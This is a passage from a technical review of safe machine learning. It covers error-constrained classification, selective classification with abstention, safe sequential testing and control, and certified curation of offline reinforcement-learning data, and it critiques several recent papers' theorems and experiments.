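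The paper also proves an upper bound on the gap, in which the part due to the threshold shrinks like n^(−1/4). At that rate, halving this part would take 16 times as much data. In the malware example, ten times as much data reduced the gap from 4.6 points to 1.4, which is close to a rate of 1/√n. The bound is probably pessimistic. As *Neyman-Pearson classification* explains, the exact rank has no explicit formula, so the proof uses a more cautious rank.

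The minimum sample size matters more in the paper's tests on real chemicals. One dataset has 365 highly active compounds, and the limit on missing them was 1%. With δ = 0.05, the algorithm would have needed to hold out 299 of them, leaving too few to train on. The experiments instead used δ between 0.3 and 0.5, and the classifier still wrongly labelled about 94% to 96% of the less active compounds as highly active. An ordinary neural network mislabelled 78% of them, but broke the limit in 67% of runs. In the paper's example of 182 held-out compounds, only the most extreme score qualifies as a threshold at δ = 0.3 or 0.4. The threshold is only part of the problem, because the task was also hard for the ordinary network, which had no such constraint.

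### More limits, wrong labels and drift

Limiting a second error rate makes the problem harder. Rava and Gang also used two bell curves two standard deviations apart, but they limited both error rates to 10% and let the classifier abstain. The oracle left 19.4% of cases undecided. With 500 held-out points per class, their method, which exactly calculates the risk of the whole search for two thresholds, left 42.2% undecided. A method that corrects for the number of threshold pairs it tests left 69.2% undecided.

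Rava and Gang's method broke a limit in at most 0.5% of runs at any separation of the bell curves, although δ allowed 5%. Its calculation also counts unsafe pairs that would pass the test for one class but fail the test for the other, so it may leave room for improvement, unlike the exact method for one threshold. *HNPclassifier* (2026), an R package, extends the umbrella algorithm to problems with several classes ranked by importance by setting one threshold after another.

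Wrong labels can make the exact method too cautious. Suppose 2% of the 1,000 programs labelled as ordinary software are really malware. Many of these mislabelled programs have high scores and push the threshold up, so the typical miss rate rises from 41% to 46%. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (2021) corrects for this by choosing a lower rank for the threshold, and still keeps the true error below the limit with high probability.

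The guarantee also assumes that future class-0 cases resemble the sample, but the proportions of the two classes can change. Xia, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion*, prove that such a change does not affect the oracle as long as the distribution within each class stays the same. They tested this on posts about strikes from a Chinese social network, where censors had removed many reports of real strikes. Ordinary classifiers missed at least two thirds of the remaining reports, while versions that used the umbrella algorithm missed 15% to 20%, within the limit of 20%.

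A change within class 0 is more dangerous. With 1,000 points, the typical threshold is 1.77, so the filter exceeds its limit if the average score of ordinary software rises by more than 0.12. With 10,000 points, the threshold is closer to the oracle's, and a rise of 0.04 is enough. More data narrows the gap but leaves less protection against drift. *Neyman-Pearson Classification under Both Null and Alternative Distributions Shift* (2025) studies learners that combine data from the old and new populations when both classes have changed.

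## Which errors dominate when classifiers may abstain

In several of the simulations above, most of the lost accuracy came from a score that ranked cases badly, and no choice of threshold could recover it. A classifier that may abstain also depends on its ranking, because it answers only when its confidence score for a prediction is above a threshold and otherwise leaves the case to someone else. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) tried to divide these classifiers' shortfall among five causes: unpredictable labels, a model that is too simple, confidence scores that rank cases wrongly, the finite size of the test sample, and a remainder that covers imperfect training and changes in the population.

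### The perfect-ordering bound

Coverage, written c, is the share of cases that the classifier answers, and selective accuracy is the share of those answers that are right. Lowering the threshold raises coverage and usually lowers selective accuracy. The accuracy–coverage curve plots selective accuracy against coverage for every threshold.

Rabanser and Papernot compare this curve with the one the same classifier would have if all its correct predictions ranked above all its wrong ones. If its accuracy on the full set of cases is a, the best possible selective accuracy is

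```
1        if c ≤ a
a / c    if c > a
```

With a = 80%, the classifier could answer 80% of cases without a mistake. At 90% coverage, it has run out of correct predictions, so it gives 10 wrong answers for every 80 right ones, and its accuracy is 80/90, or 88.9%. At full coverage, the order no longer matters and the accuracy is 80%.

The selective-classification gap is this bound minus the actual selective accuracy. Its average over all coverage levels is the area between the two curves. A classifier that abstains at random has accuracy a at every coverage level, so its average gap is −a ln a, or 17.9 percentage points when a is 80%.

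### More than knowing the distribution

Reaching the perfect-ordering bound requires knowing which individual predictions are correct, but the safe oracle knows only how probable each label is for a given set of findings.

| Kind of case | Share of all cases | Best possible accuracy | Classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 60% | 95% | 95% |
| Difficult | 20% | 90% | 70% |
| Ambiguous | 20% | 55% | 45% |

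The classifier's overall accuracy is 80%. Suppose the user allows errors on at most 5% of the answered cases. According to the perfect-ordering bound, the classifier could then answer 84% of cases. But a safe oracle that knew the whole table and could use any classifier would answer only the clear cases, which make up 60% of the total, because adding any others would push the error rate above 5%. Neither more data nor a better algorithm could close this 24-point gap without new information about each case.

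The gap to a safe oracle excludes label noise, the errors that even the best classifier makes. The minimax bounds of Kalan and colleagues for abstention use a safe oracle, so the two kinds of gap aren't comparable.

### The decomposition needs a correction

For two classes, let η be the probability that a case's label is 1, and η_h the probability that the classifier's prediction for that case is right. The theorem of Rabanser and Papernot states that the gap, apart from sampling error, is at most the sum of three terms:

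- noise: the average of 1 − max(η, 1 − η) over the answered cases
- approximation: the average of |η_h − η| over the answered cases
- ranking: the average of η_h over the share c of cases where it is highest, minus its average over the answered cases

The theorem is false as stated. If η is 0.1 everywhere and a classifier always predicts 1, the classifier is right 10% of the time. The noise term is then 0.1, and the approximation and ranking terms are zero. But at 10% coverage, the perfect-ordering bound is 1 and the actual accuracy is 0.1, so the gap is 0.9.

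The approximation term is wrongly zero wherever the classifier predicts 1, however wrong that prediction is. The corresponding term in the short proof is the average difference between η_h and the actual outcome (1 if the prediction is right, 0 if not), which is zero by the definition of η_h. The longer proof in the appendix drops a non-negative quantity from the upper bound, which can make the bound too low. The October 2025 revision still contains the fault, and Rabanser's doctoral thesis, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), gives the same theorem and short proof.

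A correct version is easy to derive. For coverage up to a,

gap = noise + excess error + ranking loss

Here excess error is max(η, 1 − η) − η_h, the difference in accuracy between the best possible rule and the classifier. Noise and excess error are averaged over the fraction c of cases with the highest η_h, which are the cases the classifier should answer. Ranking loss is the same as in the original theorem. When coverage is above a, we must also subtract 1 − a/c from the right-hand side, because any ordering would include at least that share of mistakes.

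In the example with three kinds of case, 80% coverage means answering 800 cases out of 1,000. The classifier should answer the clear and difficult ones, on which it makes 90 mistakes. Of these, 50 are noise that even the best possible rule would get wrong, and 40 are excess error. If the confidence score doesn't separate difficult cases from ambiguous ones, the classifier answers half of each instead and makes 25 more mistakes. The total is then 115 mistakes in 800, which is 14.4 points short of perfect accuracy. A safe oracle that could use any classifier would still make 50 mistakes, so the gap to it is 65 in 800, or 8.1 points. If the oracle were limited to the same hypothesis class, some of the 40 excess errors might also drop out of the gap, because the oracle would make them too.

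Outside simulations, nobody knows η, so we can't tell from a curve alone how much of its gap comes from each source of error. A flat curve at 80% could mean that every prediction has an 80% chance of being right, so reordering them wouldn't help. It could also mean that 80% of the predictions are certain to be right and the rest are certain to be wrong, but the confidence score doesn't distinguish them. The average gap is 17.9 points in both cases. The experiments therefore change one factor at a time and measure the effect on the whole gap.

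### Larger models and noisier labels

The simplest experiments use the two-moons dataset, in which the points of each class form a crescent and the two crescents interlock. Rabanser and Papernot added random noise with a standard deviation between 0.1 and 1.5, which makes the crescents overlap. They also compared models ranging from logistic regression, which can only draw a straight boundary, to a small neural network. More noise lowered the accuracy–coverage curve, and more flexible models came closer to the perfect-ordering bound.

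They then trained three networks on photographs and averaged the results over five runs. On CIFAR-100, which has small images in 100 classes, the average gap was 8.6 points for a simple network with two convolutional layers, 3.3 for the deeper ResNet-18 and 3.1 for the larger WideResNet-50. On StanfordCars, which has 196 types of car, the gaps were 17.6, 3.0 and 2.6. Replacing the simple network with ResNet-18 removed 62% of the gap on CIFAR-100 and 83% on StanfordCars, without any new training images. Moving from ResNet-18 to WideResNet-50 reduced the gaps by only another 0.2 and 0.4 points.

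Noise in real images was studied using versions of the CIFAR datasets that people had relabelled. The curves were lower for images whose labels differed most.

A smaller set of experiments tested two of Google's Gemma 3 language models, with 4 billion and 12 billion parameters. The tests were ARC-Challenge, which has school science questions, and MMLU, which covers academic and professional subjects. The confidence score was the probability of the answer's first token. The last column of the table is calculated from the accuracy.

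| Test | Model | Accuracy | Average gap (points) | Gap if it abstained at random (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 billion | 56.2% | 11.4 | 32.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | 12 billion | 68.9% | 9.1 | 25.7 |
| MMLU | 4 billion | 59.6% | 10.7 | 30.8 |
| MMLU | 12 billion | 74.5% | 8.2 | 21.9 |

Rabanser and Papernot conclude that greater capacity reduces the gap, as it did for images. The larger model made fewer mistakes, which leaves less room for a gap. As a share of the random level, the gap is 35% to 37% in all four rows, so by this measure the larger model was no better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

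They also split the MMLU questions by how well people and language models agreed on the answers. For the smaller model, the average gap was 1.8 points on the quarter with the most agreement and 31.6 on the quarter with the least. They attribute the difference to label noise. However, a question with a clear answer also falls in the low-agreement quarter if it is hard enough for language models to get wrong. Abstaining at random gives an average gap of at most 36.8 points, whatever the accuracy, so on the low-agreement questions the confidence score removed at most 14% of the gap that random abstention would leave. The experiment can't distinguish whether the mistakes were unpredictable or the score failed to predict them.

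### Why better calibration hardly helps

A classifier is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are right. Neural networks are often overconfident, and a common remedy is to rescale their confidence scores after training. If rescaling turns 0.99 into 0.90 and 0.95 into 0.80, the scores become better calibrated, but the first case still ranks above the second. As long as the ranking stays the same, the classifier answers the same cases as before at each coverage level, so its accuracy–coverage curve doesn't change.

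Calibration is useful for reading a confidence score as a probability, but a safe algorithm that sets its threshold from labelled data doesn't need it. The umbrella algorithm, for instance, uses only the ranks of the scores, so rescaling them without changing their order would leave its decisions unchanged.

The most widely used method, temperature scaling, is a partial exception. It divides a network's raw class scores by a constant T before converting them into probabilities. With two classes, this never changes the ranking of inputs by confidence, but with three or more it can. Rabanser and Papernot give an example in which the first input has raw scores of −2, −3 and −3, and the second has 0, −0.1 and −3. At T = 1, the network is 57.6% confident about the first and 51.2% about the second. At T = 3, the figures are 41.1% and 42.8%, so the second ranks higher.

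They argue in an appendix that such swaps are rare because the confidence levels of two inputs are equal only at isolated temperatures. This is unconvincing, since two inputs swap if their confidence levels cross once anywhere between temperature 1 and the chosen T. The measurements are better evidence that the effect is small. The table gives the CIFAR-100 results Rabanser reports, in percentage points. Calibration error is the average difference between confidence and accuracy over groups of predictions with similar confidence.

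| Network | Measure | Ordinary confidence | Temperature scaling | Self-adaptive training | Ensemble of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network | Average gap | 8.6 | 8.5 | 8.1 | 6.5 |
| | Calibration error | 14.2 | 0.8 | 11.6 | 1.9 |
| ResNet-18 | Average gap | 3.3 | 3.3 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| | Calibration error | 5.2 | 4.5 | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| WideResNet-50 | Average gap | 3.1 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| | Calibration error | 6.6 | 5.0 | 4.6 | 3.0 |

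For the simple network, temperature scaling removed almost all of the calibration error but barely narrowed the gap. The ensemble had a gap two points smaller, even though it was slightly less well calibrated.

### Methods that improve the ranking

In the CIFAR-100 experiments, an ensemble combining five networks trained from different random starting points reduced the average gap by 16% to 24%. The ensemble's confidence falls where the networks disagree, which provides information that a single network's score lacks. Self-adaptive training, which gradually adjusts the training labels of uncertain cases and adds an "abstain" class, reduced the gap by 6% to 15%.

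Rabanser and Papernot credit both improvements to better ranking. But these methods also change the predictions, and a more accurate classifier tends to have a smaller gap even if its ranking is no better. *Towards Better Selective Classification* similarly argues that methods with a separate selection mechanism or an extra abstention output owe their advantage to a classifier that generalises better. It gets better results by selecting cases with the classifier's own scores instead.

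Rabanser describes a method that reduces the gap without training five networks. It saves copies of one network at intermediate stages of training and lowers the confidence of cases whose predicted label kept changing. In separate experiments on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the average gap was 1.9 points with ordinary confidence, 0.9 with the saved copies and 0.7 with an ensemble.

Reordering cases helps only if the new order is better. Rabanser also recommends recalibrating by sorting scores into bins or by applying a learned transformation that combines the raw scores of different classes, because both methods can reorder cases. Rabanser and Papernot advise against both, citing evidence that they make the ranking worse. Binning, for example, gives many cases the same score, so the choice among them becomes random.

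Training a second network to predict a classifier's mistakes can show whether the classifier's ranking could be better. Rabanser and Papernot trained ResNet-18 on 80% of the training images and used the rest to fit a small network that predicts mistakes from ResNet-18's internal features. On CIFAR-100, the small network's advantage over the classifier's own confidence grew substantially during training when the classifier used ordinary or temperature-scaled confidence, but stayed near its starting level for self-adaptive training and ensembles. On StanfordCars, the small network could improve on every method except the ensemble. On CIFAR-10, it could not improve on any of them.

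The paper goes too far in concluding that a classifier is effectively as good as the oracle when the second network can't improve on its confidence. The experiments recorded how much the second network's advantage had changed since the first round of training, not how large it was, and a different network might have predicted more of the mistakes. Label noise also produces mistakes that no network can predict, and these still count towards the gap to perfect ordering.

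Comparisons between methods also depend on the measure. The average gap gives great weight to a few very confident mistakes. When cases are sorted from most to least confident, a mistake 1% of the way down the list counts about 44 times as much as one 90% of the way down. Traub et al. (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, propose averaging the share of all cases that a classifier answers and gets wrong, which reduces the ratio to about ten. Their measure substantially changed the rankings on five of the six datasets they tested. Neither average quite suits a user with a fixed error limit, who cares about the coverage at that limit.

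### When the population changes

The gap grew most, relative to its starting value, when the population changed. Rabanser and Papernot tested a CIFAR-10 classifier on images with 15 kinds of corruption, including blur, fog and digital noise. According to Rabanser, the average gap rose from 0.4 points on clean images to 10.6 at the highest severity. Rabanser and Papernot found the same pattern when they sheared, rotated or shifted the two-moons data, and when they tested a cancer detector on tissue images from a hospital system that had supplied none of its training data.

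The increase comes partly from lower accuracy, which leaves more room for a gap, and partly from networks that remain confident about images they misclassify. Like drift in the malware example, this misplaced confidence can also break a safe algorithm's guarantee.

### What the finite-sample term leaves out

The remaining term in the bound of Rabanser and Papernot is

C × √( ln(1/δ) / n )

where C is a constant and n is the number of test cases. With the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-100 and δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 1.2 points. The typical error is smaller still. If a classifier answers 8,000 images with 90% accuracy, the standard error of that accuracy is about 0.3 points. The average gaps on CIFAR-100 were 2.6 to 8.6 points, so sampling error is a minor part of them. It matters more on CIFAR-10, where the whole gap was only 0.4 points on clean images.

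The term describes how precisely a test sample measures a finished classifier. With a million test images, we could measure the gap almost exactly, but it would be just as wide. The loss from having too few training examples appears in the classifier's excess error and its ranking, so we can't conclude from this term that limited data hardly matters.

A trained network can fall short of the best possible rule for three reasons: its class contains no better model, there was too little data to find one, or the training procedure failed to find one that the data supported. Rabanser and Papernot associate excess error with the first reason, the capacity of the model class, but that term in the decomposition combines all three. Separating them would require varying the amount of training data, which these experiments did not do.

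The closest evidence comes from the thesis's experiments on training networks with differential privacy, which SNPL also draws on. On CIFAR-10, the average gap with ordinary confidence rose from 1.9 points without privacy to 10.5 under a loose privacy limit and 20.5 under a strict one. For the method that uses saved copies of the network, Rabanser reports 0.9, 9.8 and 15.2 points. The training images were the same each time, but stricter privacy let the network learn less from them. Lower accuracy explains some of the increase, but the increase is many times larger than any plausible sampling error in the test, which suggests that the information available in training matters a great deal.

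The experiments are some evidence that algorithms waste data. Better architectures and ensembles narrowed the gap with the same training images, although an ensemble of five takes about five times as much computation. The unavoidable share of the remaining gap is unknown, because the gap includes label noise and no lower bound applies to these datasets.

The decomposition also treats all mistakes alike, which Rabanser and Papernot acknowledge as a limitation. For example, the screening rule that declares everybody healthy has an average gap of only 1 point at 1% prevalence, even if it abstains at random. A version for safe learning would have to separate the error being constrained from the error being minimised.

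These experiments did not require a certified error rate, which would reduce coverage further. Suppose a user allows errors on 5% of answered cases, with δ = 0.05 and a threshold fixed in advance. An exact binomial test on 8,000 answered cases would allow 367 mistakes, or 4.6%, so the safety margin is small compared with the losses from a weak model or a poor ranking. With 300 answered cases, the test would allow only 8 mistakes, or 2.7%. The classifier would then have to abstain often enough to bring its measured error rate down to about half the limit, which could reduce coverage as much as a poor ranking does.

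## Whether more data closes the gap

In the malware example, a large enough sample would nearly close the gap, and the data did not depend on what the algorithm did. Other learners collect data by acting, so a safety limit on their actions also limits what they can find out. Others learn from old recordings, which may not contain the behaviour they need. In both cases, the gap can remain however much data accumulates.

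### Patients who arrive one at a time

Baharav, Dragazis and Pacchiano (2025), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Sampled*, prove that the gap closes for a hospital that sees patients one after another. For each patient, the hospital either pays for a test that reveals whether they are sick, or predicts the result from features such as fever and blood oxygen. It wants to use as few tests as possible while ensuring that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the share of patients misclassified so far never exceeds α. Tested patients count as correctly classified.

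The theory assumes a logistic model,

Pr( sick ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

where s is a weighted sum of the patient's features and the hospital does not know the weights. A patient with s = 0 has an even chance of being sick, and predictions become more reliable as s moves away from zero.

An oracle that knows the weights and the distribution of the features tests every patient whose score s lies between −τ and τ. It predicts that patients above this band are sick and patients below it are healthy, and each prediction is wrong with probability 1/(1 + e^|s|). Patients with scores near zero are the hardest to predict, so testing them prevents the most errors per test. The oracle uses the narrowest band that keeps the expected error rate within α.

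Baharav and colleagues scale the problem so that s lies between −1 and 1. Even the clearest prediction then has a 27% chance of being wrong, so the oracle has to test many patients. For example, with two features spread evenly over a disc and α at 10%, it tests everyone whose probability of being sick is between 36% and 64%, which is about 69% of patients.

Their algorithm, SCOUT, estimates the distribution from the features of every second patient and the weights from tested patients among the rest. It then makes the oracle's rule more cautious. It lowers α to allow for bad luck in the outcomes and for errors in both estimates, finds the band that would meet this lower limit, and widens the band further because a patient's estimated score may be slightly off. With high probability, the result includes everyone the oracle would test. The number of tests beyond the oracle's is, on average,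 at most

T₀ + C × (M/m) × √( d T log(T/δ) / (p* λ₀) )

where T is the number of patients, d the number of features and p* the share of patients the oracle tests. M and m are the highest and lowest densities of the features, λ₀ measures how much the features of the oracle's tested patients vary in the direction where they vary least, and T₀ and C are constants. Ignoring the logarithm, a hospital that wasted 1,000 tests on its first 10,000 patients would waste about 10,000 on its first million. The wasted share would fall from 10% to 1%, and would keep falling.

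The gap closes because SCOUT takes the cautious action, testing, whenever it is unsure, and each test yields a label that can improve its estimate of the weights. The oracle tests a fixed share of patients too, so most of SCOUT's tests don't add to the gap.

The proof assumes that patients are drawn independently from an unchanging population and that their features vary continuously, with no combination too rare or too common. This last condition rules out the large groups with identical scores that kept the gap open in Rigollet and Tong's example.

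It also needs p* to be above zero. The paper's scaling guarantees this for any α below 27%, but real diseases may not fit that scaling. If a disease is as rare as tuberculosis was in the Ugandan survey, an oracle could stay within a 5% limit on all errors without testing anyone, so every test a learner used to discover this would count as excess. Baharav and colleagues leave this case open. As an extension, they suggest separate limits for missed cases and false alarms, which would suit tuberculosis screening better.

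The constants in the published rule are very large. In the disc example with δ = 0.05, the correction for errors in the weights alone would make SCOUT test every patient until it had seen more than 20 million. A simplified version did much better in simulations with two and eight features. Its excess tests grew more slowly than the number of patients, and its error rate started far below α and rose towards it without exceeding it. The simulations support the theorem's rate, but a hospital can't use the theorem to work out how many patients it would need.

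In the same simulations, the oracle often exceeded α because its band meets the limit only on average. Some of the excess therefore comes from requiring a stronger guarantee. In the disc example, a hospital with the oracle's knowledge would still need more than a hundred extra tests over 10,000 patients to finish below 10% errors with 95% probability. Better estimation could not remove these extra tests, and their number also grows like √T.

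### Evidence that comes too late

Caution can also prevent a learner from getting information. Saligrama (2026), in *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?*, considers a controller that does not know which of several models describes the system it runs. The controller must keep the probability of ever breaking a safety limit small under every model that was plausible at the start. The benchmark is a safe oracle that knows the true model.

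To match the oracle, the controller may have to take an action that would be disastrous if another model were true. Saligrama defines commitment as the first action after which the controller could no longer continue safely under that other model. The controller must gather the evidence for this action beforehand, because the observation the action produces arrives too late. The relevant quantity is therefore the precommitment information, the most evidence a safe controller can gather before it commits.

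In one example, a controller runs a device that can overheat. In each of T rounds, the controller chooses a power level u between 0 and 1 and earns a reward of u. The device starts with thermal headroom d₀ = 2, which must never fall below zero. Each round uses up θu² of the headroom, where θ = 0 for a healthy device and θ = 1 for a worn one. After each round, the controller reads a sensor that shows θu plus random noise with standard deviation σ = 1.

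If the device is healthy, the oracle runs it at full power every round and earns T. A controller that can't rule out wear has to keep the sum of all its u² at or below 2. It earns the most within this limit by using the same power every round, for a total of √(2T), or about 45 over 1,000 rounds.

The same budget limits what the controller can learn. Evidence here comes in nats, and one nat typically multiplies the odds in favour of the true model by about 2.7. A round at power u supplies

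θ²u² / 2σ² = u²/2 nats

so the whole budget supplies at most 1 nat, whether the controller spends it in two rounds at full power or in thousands of tiny steps. Saligrama allows the controller to overheat a worn device with probability at most 1/T². Committing reliably on a healthy device at that level of risk takes about 2 ln T nats.

| | 1,000 rounds | 1,000,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle's reward on a healthy device | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
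| Most a controller can earn without committing | 45 | 1,414 |
| Evidence needed (nats) | 13.8 | 27.6 |
| Evidence available (nats) | 1 | 1 |
| Share of the oracle's advantage lost, simplified bound | at least 18% | at least 18% |
| Share of the oracle's advantage lost, exact bound | at least 90% | at least 96% |

The simplified lower bound on the loss is ½e^(−I), where I is the available evidence. With I = 1, a safe learner loses at least about 18% of the oracle's advantage at any horizon. The exact form of the theorem gives a much larger lower bound, which grows with the number of rounds, and the actual loss is larger still. With I = 1 and T = 1,000, even the best possible statistical test would let the controller switch to full power on a healthy device in only about one run in 2,400.

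The gap remains even if the limit is fixed, unlike 1/T², which becomes stricter as the horizon grows. If the controller may overheat a worn device with probability 5%, however many rounds there are, the best test lets it commit on 41% of healthy devices, and it loses the oracle's advantage on the other 59%. Running for longer doesn't help, because the controller has no headroom left that it can safely use for learning.

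Milder wear makes the problem worse. A device with θ = 0.1 could run at full power for 20 rounds, yet those rounds would yield only 0.1 nats. Saligrama also proves that the loss grows in proportion to T in a more standard control problem, where the controller regulates a linear system without knowing which of its two inputs uses up a hidden safety margin.

Changing the device or its sensor can achieve what more rounds cannot. If the device recovered 0.1 units of headroom per round, the controller could collect 13.8 nats in about 256 rounds. A sensor that measures the remaining headroom directly would work even without recovery. Once the controller had used half of a worn device's headroom, the healthy and worn devices would differ permanently by one unit. Each further reading would add half a nat at no risk, so fewer than 30 readings would provide the 13.8 nats.

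Limited evidence can still help if the controller can adapt partially. In another of Saligrama's examples, one of eight components is drifting towards failure, and the controller can safely make 36 noisy inspections before it has to act. It then protects every component it hasn't ruled out, and its output per round falls in proportion to the number it protects. In simulations of 1,000 rounds, it protected 3.6 components on average and identified the faulty one in only 10.6% of runs. It earned 39% of the oracle's reward, compared with 16% if it had protected all eight throughout.

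### When braking is also measuring

The obstacle disappears if the safe action is informative and the controller can repeat it. In Saligrama's braking example, a vehicle with brakes of unknown strength θ repeatedly drives towards a wall. The reward is the vehicle's speed at the start of each approach, and the vehicle must always stop in time. From a distance D, the highest safe speed is √(2Dθ).

The controller computes a confidence interval for θ and chooses its speed as if θ were at the lower end. It then brakes as hard as it can, which is the safest action and also gives a new measurement of θ. A reset returns the vehicle to its starting point, so braking does not limit later approaches. Over T approaches, the total speed lost relative to the oracle is of order √(T log T), so the average loss per approach shrinks towards zero as T grows.

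In the simulation, D = 1 and the true θ is 1, but the controller is given only the range 0.5 to 1.5 for θ. The oracle's speed is 1.41. Calculations from the published formula show that a typical controller stays at the most cautious speed, 1.00, for about 15 approaches, then reaches 1.27 after 100 and 1.39 after 5,000. A controller that never updated would stay at 1.00, so its total loss would grow in proportion to T.

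More measurements do not remove the need for a safety margin. A controller that treated its best estimate of θ as exact would overestimate the brakes half the time, no matter how many measurements it had. The overshoots would get smaller, but the chance of at least one would reach 82% by the eleventh approach.

The overheating device and the vehicle are extremes. In systems between them, evidence keeps growing, but more slowly than the number of rounds. Saligrama leaves that general case unresolved. Even plentiful evidence doesn't guarantee success, because the controller also needs a safe route from its cautious behaviour to the oracle's.

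### Learning from recordings

In offline reinforcement learning, the learner has to produce a policy from a fixed pool of recorded runs and can't run any experiments. Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, try to make this safe by certifying the training data. Each run has a cost, which is the sum of its safety violations, and the policy's average cost must stay within a budget.

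The procedure trains a scoring function on comparisons of which of two short clips is safer, then uses it to rank complete runs. It draws 200 runs at random and records only whether each one exceeded the budget. An exact statistical test uses these labels to look for a set of high-ranking runs in which at most a share α exceeded the budget. With α = 25% and δ = 0.1, the test has at most a 10% chance of certifying a set in which more than 25% of runs exceeded the budget. A policy then learns to imitate the runs in the set (behaviour cloning). If no set passes, the procedure reports that it has no certificate and uses a cautiously chosen set instead.

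The cloned policies stayed within budget on 12 of 15 simulated tasks, but only four of those tasks had a certificate. More labels can produce a certificate only if the ranking yields a clean enough set. On one navigation task, the cleanest candidate set was 12.7 percentage points below the limit, and 140 labels were enough for a certificate half the time. With a margin of 3.7 points, that took 1,064 labels, and with 1.4 points, 3,200 were not enough.

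On six of the 14 tasks in this comparison, at least 25% of the runs in every candidate set were unsafe. Haroon and Fleming prove that on such a pool the procedure returns a certificate with probability at most δ, however many labels it has, and that any certificate it returns is false. On a task with a simulated four-legged robot, 25 of 6,000 random draws of 200 labels produced a certificate, all of them false. A better ranking might still produce sets with a smaller share of unsafe runs, since at least 9% of the runs in every pool were safe.

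Even perfect knowledge of which runs are safe may not be enough to learn a safe policy. As a control, Haroon and Fleming cloned every run that was truly within budget. On two navigation tasks, PointButton2 and PointCircle2, the resulting policies had average costs of 32.9 and 44.2, above the budget of 25.

Every run in the training set was safe, so unlike in the earlier sections, there was no error rate to estimate and no safety margin to shrink. The failure arises when the policy is learned from the data. A run with a cost of 24 counts as safe, so safe runs can leave little room for mistakes. A clone also copies them imperfectly, and once it drifts from the recorded paths, it has to extrapolate to situations that no safe run covers.

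### Too few recordings or the wrong ones

Haroon and Fleming conclude that the contents of the pools prevent any selection from working on these two tasks, but their results support this for only one. The table also includes Swimmer, the third task on which their procedure failed. The last column is for a constrained decision transformer, a learner that uses the cost of every step in the full pool and takes a target cost, here 5.

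| Task | Budget | Clone of all truly safe runs | Clone of the procedure's set | Clone of a larger set with the same ranking | Decision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointButton2 | 25 | 32.9 | 28.4 | 30.2 | 103.3 |
| PointCircle2 | 25 | 44.2 | 87.2 | 82.4 | 10.2 |
| Swimmer | 20 | 36.8 | 58.9 | 14.6 | 6.9 |

On PointCircle2, the decision transformer learned from the same recordings as cloning and stayed far below the budget. The recordings therefore contained enough information for a safe policy, and cloning failed to extract it. On PointButton2, every method tested exceeded the budget, so it is more plausible there that the recordings lacked the necessary behaviour. But the best result was only 3.4 above the budget, and a somewhat better learner might have closed that difference.

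Haroon and Fleming present Swimmer as proof that a clean training set does not guarantee a safe policy. Only 14.5% of the runs in its set were unsafe, below the 25% limit, yet the clone's cost averaged 58.9, almost three times the budget. But this set was the cautious fallback and had no certificate. A larger set built with the same ranking produced a safe policy, which suggests that the fallback contained too few runs to imitate well. The evidence is weak because the average cost comes from five training runs and has a margin of error of 62.

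Swimmer did get a certificate under a looser limit of 40% unsafe runs, but the clone trained on that data had an average cost of 24, again above the budget of 20. Here certified data did lead to an unsafe policy, though the average cost has a margin of error of 14. This doesn't contradict the certificate, which covers only the composition of the training set.

A learner can also fail with unlimited recordings that include perfect behaviour. Haroon and Fleming construct a corridor in which every step offers a safe and a risky action. In one version, a fifth of the recorded runs come from an expert who always acts safely, and the rest come from a policy that acts safely 70% of the time. The safe action therefore makes up 76% of the recorded choices at each step. A policy cloned from all the runs chooses it with that probability, so it gets through ten steps safely only 6% of the time. More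 recordings would only make the estimate of that 76% more precise. Cloning only the runs without a risky action gives a perfectly safe policy.

Using less data can be safer. On the navigation tasks CarGoal1 and PointGoal1, the decision transformer trained on all the data had a cost of about 37, against a budget of 25, and lowering its target did not bring it within budget. When it was trained only on the certified sets, its costs were 6.8 and 5.4. Its reward also fell by more than 70% on both tasks, so training on less data may have fixed the safety problem but created a large performance gap.

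More runs from the same source should narrow the gap if a learner has too few data, but a learner with the wrong kind of data needs runs from a different source, such as a more careful controller. Haroon and Fleming varied the number of safety labels and which runs they selected, but collected no new recordings. A useful test on PointButton2 would be to add the same number of runs from each kind of source and compare the resulting policies. If only the careful controller's runs brought the cost below 25, that would mean the original pool lacked the behaviour the task requires.

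## Whether assumptions and chosen labels can replace data

Runs from a more careful controller would give a learner information that its old recordings lack. When such runs are unavailable, a designer can instead make an assumption about the unobserved outcomes. This requires no new data, but if the assumption is false, the guarantee may fail without any sign of trouble in the data. In other problems, the learner can choose which cases to label so that each label provides more information.

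### Outcomes that a fixed rule hides

In *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) study a risk assessment that US judges consult when deciding whether to release an arrested person before trial. One part scores the risk of new violent crime. For example, a current violent offence adds two or three points, and a pending charge adds one. The assessment flags everyone with four points or more.

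Because this rule is fixed, people with three points never had a flag and people with four always did. More cases decided under it would not show what happens to four-point people without a flag. Importance sampling can't help, because it divides by the old rule's probability of the action, which is zero here.

The method starts from a set of outcome models that the designer considers plausible. Each model gives the chance of a good outcome for every kind of person, with and without a flag. The method discards the models that contradict the observed outcomes. It then scores every candidate rule by the least favourable model that remains:

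safe rule = the rule that maximises ( min over plausible models of average utility )

The existing rule's results are known, so all the remaining models give it the same utility, and its worst case equals its true utility. The chosen rule's worst case is at least as good. If the true model is in the set, the chosen rule's true utility is no lower than its worst case, so the chosen rule can't be worse than the existing one. Safety here means doing no worse than current practice, rather than keeping an error rate below α.

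### A larger set of models means a larger gap

Suppose 90% of people at every score avoid violent crime under their current treatment. The designer assumes that one extra point changes this share by at most 3 percentage points if the treatment stays the same. The table gives the costs of violent crime as multiples of the cost of one flag.

| Points | Avoid violent crime with a flag (observed) | Avoid violent crime without a flag (possible range) | Removing the flag is safe if a violent crime costs less than |
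|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90% | 87–93% | 33 |
| 5 | 90% | 84–96% | 17 |
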